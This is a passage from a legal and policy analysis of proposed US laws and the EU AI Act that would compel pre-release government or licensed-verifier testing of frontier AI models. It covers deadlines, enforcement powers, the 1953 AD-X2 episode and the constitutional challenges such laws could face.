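Drafters also need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined. That is scientifically correct, but developers change their models constantly, and a law that required a full test after every change would give testers more work than they could handle. Both House bills use the idea of a "substantial modification".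 The FRONTIER Act's examples include releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Commerce would write the detailed criteria.

### Who tests, and what must a developer hand over?

Gottheimer's bill would have the government do the testing. The NSA would have "full access," according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, and would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would also have to hand over information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.

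A Senate bill would go further on access by requiring developers to provide a model's weights, code and training data on request. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025 to create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explained that developers could not release a covered model, even as open source, unless they were complying.

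If the department had a model's weights, it could run the model on its own computers and remove the safeguards, as CAISI already does with Chinese open-weight models. But a government computer holding the weights of every leading American model would be a major target for foreign spies. For most tests, access to a version without safeguards on the developer's computers would be enough, so a law could require developers to hand over weights only when their own systems prevent a fair test.

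The FRONTIER Act gives this work to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Once a very large developer hired it, the verifier would have a right to access the developer's staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else reasonably necessary. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

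Under this arrangement, the government would receive the verifier's report and, on request, its "supporting materials". That phrase most naturally means test results and notes. It is unlikely to give the government a right to the model, particularly since the bill states the verifier's access to "systems" in a separate provision.

The verifier's report would also differ from a pre-deployment test. It would cover whether the developer's safety plan, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, on a six-month schedule that isn't tied to launches. A developer could receive a good report in March and release a much stronger model in May. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the result before launching.

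Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He seems right about weapons, where the most useful test questions may be classified. For other risks, private verifiers could hire faster and pay better than a federal agency. A legal right of access would help them. Kalkar and colleagues report that when evaluators depended on developers' goodwill, developers limited what evaluators could see and demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times.

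Even with a legal right of access, a verifier hired by the company it tests has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep its client. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have had the same problem. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest, and it would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved proved inadequately protected. But it would also protect a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe it failed to foresee, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

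The verification duty might also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, or never if no applicant qualified. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce granted that licence in September, developers wouldn't need a verifier until September 2028.

NIST's role shrank between the June draft and the July bill. The draft would have made CAISI the main licensing body for verifiers, according to Kalkar and colleagues. CAISI would also have received reports of serious incidents, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act gives both jobs to the new Under Secretary.

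The draft's other plans for CAISI were closer to its present work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that they would have written the centre into law to evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary guidelines, and authorised $100 million a year for three years. That is ten times its current funding. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", also abbreviated CAISI, in the Commerce Department (House Science Committee, 2026).

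### One release under the American AI Security Act

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force in 2027 and a developer has finished a model the Act covers. On 1 March, the developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with its own test results and launch plans. The NSA has 30 days to review the model, until 31 March, and can extend the review once, until 30 April.

In the easiest case, the NSA finds nothing serious and finishes on 22 March. The developer can then launch, having lost three weeks at most. It may have lost less if it was still preparing its servers and customer support.

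Suppose the NSA suspects on 25 March that the model can find flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. It takes the extension, confirms the problem on 20 April and recommends a filter for requests to find such flaws, plus early access for the software's owners. The developer would generally have to carry out the recommendations before deploying the model. If that takes three weeks, it can launch on 11 May. The NSA and the developer may still disagree about whether the filter is good enough, so the law or Commerce's rules need to specify who decides.

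In the last case, the NSA is busy and has issued no recommendations by 30 April. The bill permits deployment if the government doesn't complete the required process in time, so the developer could launch the next day, even if a tester had seen worrying signs but hadn't finished the work.

This default protects developers from an agency that stalls, whether through overwork, caution or spite, but it also means that a shortage of testers leads to more untested releases. If five developers each released six covered models or major updates a year, and the average review took 45 days, the NSA would have about four reviews under way at any time. A staff large enough for that average could still fall behind if two companies launched in the same week and both models needed more work.

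Other federal laws handle deadlines in different ways. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a slow review keeps the drug off the market. Companies planning a large merger normally notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the wait continues until the companies supply them, and usually for another 30 days after that. The companies may then complete the merger unless the government goes to court.

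The merger rule would suit AI better. It would let a developer launch if the government did nothing, but not if the developer had caused the delay by answering questions slowly. Without that exception, a company that expected a bad result would have an incentive to answer slowly.

The review would also begin again after a substantial modification. If the developer gave the model control of its users' computers in July, it might face another 30 to 60 days of review. That may be justified, because a model that could previously only give bad advice could now take harmful actions itself. But developers could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how the law defines "substantial."

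### What a bad result triggers

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would recommend corrections but couldn't stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then give its opinion of that response, which would go to the government. A developer could reject the advice as long as it reported honestly, unless Commerce's rules required a particular correction. The developer would also have to publish the verifier's report, with sensitive passages removed, so its customers and future opponents in court could read much of the criticism.

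The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a stronger power over models that pose an imminent "catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A verifier that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

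A provisional order served on 1 June would bind the developer at once. The developer would have until 11 June to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 16 July. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order based on written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings.

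The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, the developer could generally sue only on constitutional grounds. Six weeks without ordinary judicial review is a long time for a company whose main product is offline, but it is much better than what Anthropic had in June. The Secretary would have to state what would end the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how to fix it.

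The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause looks like a response to the Fable episode, but it might not have prevented that episode. Lutnick's formal reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

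A very large developer that refused a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. By definition, such a company has averaged more than $4.5 million a day in revenue over three years, so it could choose to pay the fine during an important launch. The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction matters more, because a company that disobeys a court can face mounting sanctions. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

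The AI Kill Switch Act shows that Congress could create emergency powers without requiring testing. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Without access to models, however, the Secretary might not learn that a model is dangerous until it has caused harm.

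### What Europe and the states already require

The European Union's AI Act is a working example of compulsory access. It applies to general-purpose models offered on the European market, including American ones, and has special rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

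Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

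Article 101 sets the fine for refusing either request at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, the Commission doesn't appear to have publicly announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine under them. It's hard to judge their value from so short a record, especially since the Commission may begin with a private "structured dialogue" and get what it wants without a formal request.

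Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not require routine testing before release. The Commission needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, and the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that duties to manage systemic risk begin during training, but it would have a stronger case for evaluating a model that Europeans can already use.

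American states have concentrated on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five such organisations.

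An Illinois audit will let an outsider examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks. It won't give a state laboratory access to the model, and a developer may launch several models between yearly audits.

| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer or model | Does a government get the model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, before release | Referred to two House committees |
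| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Yes, including its weights on request | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No | Referred to a House committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers | No | Split into separate bills |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its appointed experts | Yes, on a reasoned request | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditors | No | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |

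Congress might replace the state laws before Illinois's audits begin. The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports for AI developers. The June draft's override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July bill sets no end date. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But it argued that the override of state laws was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. That objection is stronger for a permanent override, since the verification duty might take years to begin.

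### The battery additive that cost a director his job

If Congress requires companies to submit models, it must also decide whether the testers should enforce the law. A test result can cause trouble even for a laboratory with no power over the product. In 1953, the Commerce Secretary asked the director of NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to resign after the bureau found that a battery additive didn't work.

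Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to revive dying car batteries. It was mostly sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, both cheap salts. NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, compared treated and untreated batteries and found that the powder made no useful difference. The bureau couldn't stop Ritchie from selling it, but the Post Office and the FTC could act against false claims, and both had asked for the bureau's help.

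In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that stopped Ritchie from doing business by mail. He had loyal customers and friends in the Senate, and President Eisenhower's new administration was sympathetic to small firms. The Commerce Department intervened, and the Post Office suspended the order within days. At the end of March the Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks told senators that the bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it ignored the verdict of the market.

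Scientists protested, and hundreds of the bureau's staff were reportedly ready to resign. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported the bureau's work and its conclusion about AD-X2. But the Post Office had already cancelled its fraud order, and the FTC dismissed its case in 1956, so Ritchie could keep selling the product.

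Supporters of separate bodies can point out that Astin's lack of power helped him. Nobody could plausibly accuse him of wanting to collect a fine, so the argument was about whether the powder worked, which other scientists could check. But separation didn't protect him from dismissal, and the agencies that could have acted on his correct result never achieved lasting enforcement.

An AI tester would be harder to defend because outside scientists couldn't repeat a test on an unreleased model, whereas any chemist could buy a packet of AD-X2 and test it. When the White House forced out Collin Burns as CAISI's director in 2026, the stated concern was his former employer, and he didn't get the job back.

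### Should the tester also enforce?

The best reason to separate testing from enforcement is to encourage candour. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, began a programme for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA had the expertise to analyse them and no power to punish anyone. AI developers gave testers unprotected models and internal documents in 2025, and they might have been more guarded with an agency that could fine them for what it found.

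Enforcement could also damage the measurements. A good laboratory reports uncertainty and changes its methods when it finds better ones, but a regulator needs a rule it can defend in court for years. It may keep an outdated test because it has already punished companies under it. Congress has also told NIST to make American industry more competitive, and an agency that helps companies sell AI while deciding whether they may sell it will face suspicion from both sides.

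Kalkar and colleagues make the related point that private verifiers should not decide which risks warrant regulation. Measuring how often a model helps with a cyberattack is a technical job, but deciding how much help is too much involves weighing the model's benefits against other people's safety. Officials who answer to voters should make that choice.

One argument for having a single body test models and enforce the law is that few people can do the testing, and CAISI has struggled to recruit enough of them for one organisation. If Congress created a separate enforcement agency without its own experts, that agency would either accept every finding without understanding it or ask other scientists to repeat the test. Neither is a good option a few days before a launch. The FDA both examines the evidence on a drug and decides whether to approve it, and its scientists can explain to their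 own managers why a result matters.

When one body tests and another enforces, the enforcer can also respond to a warning by asking for more evidence, and each can later blame the other for the delay. If one agency does both, Congress knows whom to question. A group of senators proposed combining the two roles in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and the bill would have banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

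Gottheimer's choice of the NSA raises a different conflict of interest. The agency would test models and make recommendations that developers generally had to follow, but it also breaks into foreign networks. It might be tempted to keep an unusually good hacking model for its own use, or to stay quiet about a flaw the model had found in widely used software. A law that gives the NSA access should therefore restrict what the agency may do with the model, and should probably give CAISI's civilian testers access too.

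Congress could give NIST the right to obtain a model without making it a full regulator, by leaving decisions about releases to someone else. NIST already has similar authority after a building collapses, when it can compel evidence but can't order anyone to build differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has suggested a similar division. It wants CAISI to lead the development of mandatory requirements and Congress to provide for permanent enforcement, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

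That division seems the best option because it fixes CAISI's main weakness, its dependence on the developer's consent, without making its scientists responsible for punishment. To prevent a repeat of AD-X2, the law should also require the enforcing official to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, and to report to Congress if they reject it.

The official who enforces the law should also not be the testers' boss. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce, who already oversees NIST, issue emergency orders. Weeks was Secretary of Commerce when he dismissed Astin.

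## Would a testing requirement survive a constitutional challenge?

If Congress clearly required developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, that would answer the objection that an agency had exceeded its powers, but a developer could still argue that the law was unconstitutional. It would probably rely on the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches, the Fifth Amendment's requirement of compensation when the government takes private property, and the First Amendment's protection of speech. No court appears to have ruled on a duty to submit an AI model for testing, so both sides would have to argue from cases about hotels, pesticides and films.

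### Is a compulsory test a search?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Government testing of a released model through ordinary customer access would hardly count as a search, because the developer sells the same access to anyone. But developers keep unreleased models on private computers and show them to few outsiders, so a court would probably treat compelled access to one as a search, although no court has ruled on this.

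Courts are more flexible about inspections that enforce a regulation than about searches for evidence of a crime. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, such as names, addresses and licence plates, and to show the records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked immediate arrest, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the duty to show the records by five votes to four, holding that owners must have an opportunity for "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker hears their objection before they face a penalty for refusing.

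A developer could argue that demanding its model is far more intrusive than inspecting a guest register, because the model may be worth more than everything else the company owns. If fines began as soon as the developer refused, the law would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance.

Congress could fix that defect with a short procedure. Adapted from the one that the Supreme Court described for hotels, it might work like this:

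1. The agency sends the developer an administrative subpoena that names the model, the form of access and the date. It doesn't need a judge's approval or any evidence that the developer has broken a rule.
2. A developer that considers the demand excessive asks a neutral official, such as an administrative law judge, to cancel or narrow it. Most developers would probably just comply.
3. The official rules on the objection. The agency can penalise the developer only if it loses and still refuses.

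If the agency feared tampering, it could ask a judge for a warrant without notifying the developer first. A developer with advance notice might substitute a weaker version of the model while its objection was pending.

Congress could omit this review only if frontier AI counted as a "closely regulated" industry. The Supreme Court has recognised just four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in those industries, inspections without a warrant must serve a substantial government interest, be necessary, and be regular enough under the law to limit officials' discretion. The Court had upheld a mining law that required at least four inspections a year, while Los Angeles set no limit on how often the police could search a hotel.

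The government could reasonably argue that AI belongs on the list of closely regulated industries. In *Patel*, the Court stressed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does pose such a risk, and a rule requiring one test before each release would apply regularly. But the four industries already on the list also had a history of government oversight, which frontier developers largely lack.

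Lower courts still disagree about how far the exception extends. *Johnson v. Smith* was a challenge to a Kansas law that makes kennels open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists factors that the judges considered relevant, including any history of warrantless inspections, the extent of regulation and whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes. The first two would weigh against treating frontier AI as closely regulated.

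Business groups want courts to keep the exception narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Second Circuit brief, *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, calls a district court's use of the exception "improperly broad". Rory Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, read *Patel* as restricting the exception. Congress would be unwise to rely on the exception when a review procedure would burden the testers so little.

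A testing law should also keep testers away from customers' conversations with a model. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to user data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the users encrypted it. Testers rarely need that data, because they can ask a model their own questions to measure whether it helps with hacking.

### Does a test take the developer's property?

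The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered how this rule applies to a company that must reveal secrets to sell a dangerous product.

Pesticide makers had to register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and support each application with test data. Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's application, and to disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million developing its health, safety and environmental data, argued that this took its property.

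The Court agreed that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such. Their value lies in the owner's power to exclude others, so disclosure destroys them. But whether the EPA had taken anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
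|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data confidential | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would protect data that the company designated as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke that promise and Monsanto didn't receive adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose much of the data, and competitors could rely on it after ten years | No |

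Monsanto had no claim over the latest data because it knew the terms and chose to submit the data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. Congress could set similar terms for AI by making a test a condition of selling a frontier model. The government's position would be stronger in one respect, because the EPA wanted to share Monsanto's data with competitors and the public, while a tester that keeps a model secret leaves its commercial value intact.

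The comparison with pesticides is weaker if the law requires developers to hand over weights, because the weights are largely the product itself, while Monsanto's data only described its products. A competitor with a toxicology report would still need a factory, but one with the weights could run the model as soon as it had enough computers. A leak could therefore destroy most of the value of a model that the developer had spent billions of dollars to build.

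A later case gives developers a better argument. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them hand over in some years. The government cited *Monsanto* to argue that the growers had accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the owner gives up a constitutional right. He also distinguished *Monsanto*, which involved dangerous pesticides, from a case about raisins, which he called "a healthy snack."

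The government could argue that a frontier model is more like the pesticide, but this depends on evidence that the models covered by the law are dangerous. It could also argue that the developer keeps its own copy of the weights, while the growers lost their raisins. No court has decided whether the government takes property when it compels a company to provide a copy of a model for testing.

The government could avoid most of this dispute by running its tests on the developer's computers. Requiring access to private property can still be a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said health and safety inspections generally won't be takings when the government makes access a condition of a permit or licence.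 A pre-deployment test fits that description fairly well if the law ties it to permission to release the model.

Developers could also object to a law that covered models they had already built. Before 1972 Monsanto had no promise of confidentiality, and the Supreme Court thought that a company in such a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, was "frankly puzzled" by this reasoning. She pointed out that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, a period in which the majority said Monsanto could expect secrecy. An AI developer could add that its own industry was barely regulated when it made its investments.

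Hattingh (2026) replies in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies couldn't reasonably assume that new rules wouldn't follow, because AI regulation was in its infancy. That seems right for a new testing law, but Congress should still be careful with models that developers have already lent to CAISI. If a testing agreement promised confidentiality, the developer would be in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978.

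A successful takings claim might not stop the tests. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court overturned an order that had blocked the EPA, because the company could sue the government for money under the Tucker Act. The government could owe an enormous sum if officials disclosed a leading model's weights. If foreign spies stole the weights from a government computer, the developer would have a harder case, since courts usually ask whether the government intended the loss or should have expected it.

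### What xAI's lawsuit has tested so far

The closest current case is xAI's suit to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge found xAI "not likely to succeed" on its takings claim as presented, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI hadn't identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field.

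A developer defending its weights wouldn't have that problem, because it could point to specific files, show how closely it guards them and explain what a competitor could do with them. xAI's early defeat is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a law that demands weights. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that forced publication could still be a taking if training datasets qualify as trade secrets, and that AB 2013 applies to systems released before it was enacted.

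Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, identifies a safer design in another California law, SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. He calls this a "safety valve". A federal law could similarly require that sensitive results go only to officials. Hattingh also suggests disclosure to regulators to meet some of the public interest while revealing less.

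xAI came closer to winning on free speech. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". He treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. That was enough doubt to keep the case alive, but not to suspend the law.

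xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in the case, which argues that the public needs more information about these systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision ten days later.

The same court has distinguished between types of disclosure. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A duty to report a test score may therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to publish a written account of a product's dangers.

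### Is a model speech?

A law that only required developers to give testers access to a model would not make them say anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that cut federal funding to universities that didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them because the law regulated what the schools had to do, not what they could say. A duty to let testers use a model looks similar. A First Amendment objection would be stronger if the law also made developers delay a model's release or change its answers.

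Mark and Scher examine a stricter scheme, in which developers need the government's approval to release a model. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think it probably also protects a model's output as the user's speech, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

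Mark and Scher base their argument about weights partly on *Bernstein*, a case about an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protected the program's source code, because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. The panel left open whether object code, the version a machine runs, is also protected, since Snuffle didn't involve any. Mark and Scher nevertheless say that the court denied object code this protection, and they compare weights to it. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

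*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) better supports the argument that model weights are not speech. The Second Circuit reasoned that computer instructions count as speech if they convey information that a human can understand. Hardly anyone can learn much by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. A developer of open-weight models could answer that researchers study published weights and build on them, so publishing weights is a way of sharing knowledge. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

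Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. A developer could argue that choosing how a model answers is like a newspaper choosing what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

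### If release is speech, can the government make developers wait?

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies. Courts almost never allow a direct ban on publication. To get one, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. They argue that a licensing scheme is easier to defend if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and requires the government to justify a refusal.

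The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the law let the censors delay a film too long without going to court. The Court didn't rule out every requirement to submit a film in advance. It had upheld one 5–4 in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961).

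The need for prompt judicial review could be a problem for an AI testing law. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected a Chicago scheme for reviewing films that allowed 50 to 57 days before a dispute reached a judge. The American AI Security Act would allow a review of up to 60 days. A court could still uphold the bill, since it may give a model less protection than a film, and testing a model takes longer than watching a film. But making a developer wait out the whole period before it could go to court would be legally risky.

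The standard a court applies would also depend on what the tests examine. A "content-neutral" rule applies regardless of the ideas expressed, and the government can defend it by showing that it is substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher would like courts to treat safety tests as content-neutral because the tests target dangerous conduct. They concede, however, that tests for biological weapons knowledge may count as restrictions on content. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts seldom find that it has.

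Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that the government could meet this standard. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes. Mark and Scher argue that an open release could also help dangerous people. But *Holder* concerned speech that people coordinated with known terrorist groups, and a developer that publishes a model for everyone isn't coordinating with them. The Court said it wasn't suggesting that a restriction on independent speech would survive.

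Their general conclusion still seems right, especially for a law narrower than the one they defend. The government could defend a duty to allow testing without winning every argument about licensing. Congress could reduce the risk further by putting that duty in a separate section from any power to delay a release, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

### Which safeguards remove the most legal risk?

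This ranking assumes that the law requires a test before release:

| Rank | Feature | Main risk it reduces | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt judicial review | An unreasonable search; an unlawful restraint on speech | Whether frontier AI is closely regulated |
| 2 | Confidentiality | A taking of trade secrets; compelled speech | How *Monsanto* applies to an AI model submitted for testing |
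| 3 | Access without transfer of weights | A taking of the model itself | Whether compelling a copy for testing is a taking |
| 4 | Time limits | An unlawful restraint on speech | Whether releasing a model is protected speech |

Judicial review matters most because a court could strike down the law outright for lacking it, as happened in *Patel*. The developer needs a chance to object before it faces a penalty, and prompt access to a judge if the government delays its model's launch.

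Confidentiality comes next because it prevents the disclosure that would destroy a trade secret and spares developers from having to publish statements they dispute. Congress should write any exceptions to confidentiality into the law at the start. If it promised complete secrecy and later let officials publish the results, the government could owe developers compensation for models they submitted under the earlier promise.

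Keeping the weights on the developer's computers avoids the comparison with the raisin growers. This measure ranks third because a takings claim would probably lead to compensation and leave the law in force. If Congress allowed some transfers, it could also provide a way to pay for any loss.

Time limits matter most if a developer must wait for the test result before selling its model. Without a deadline, even a developer with nothing to hide could lose months of sales. Time limits can't replace judicial review, though, because an agency could meet its deadline and still make an unlawful demand.
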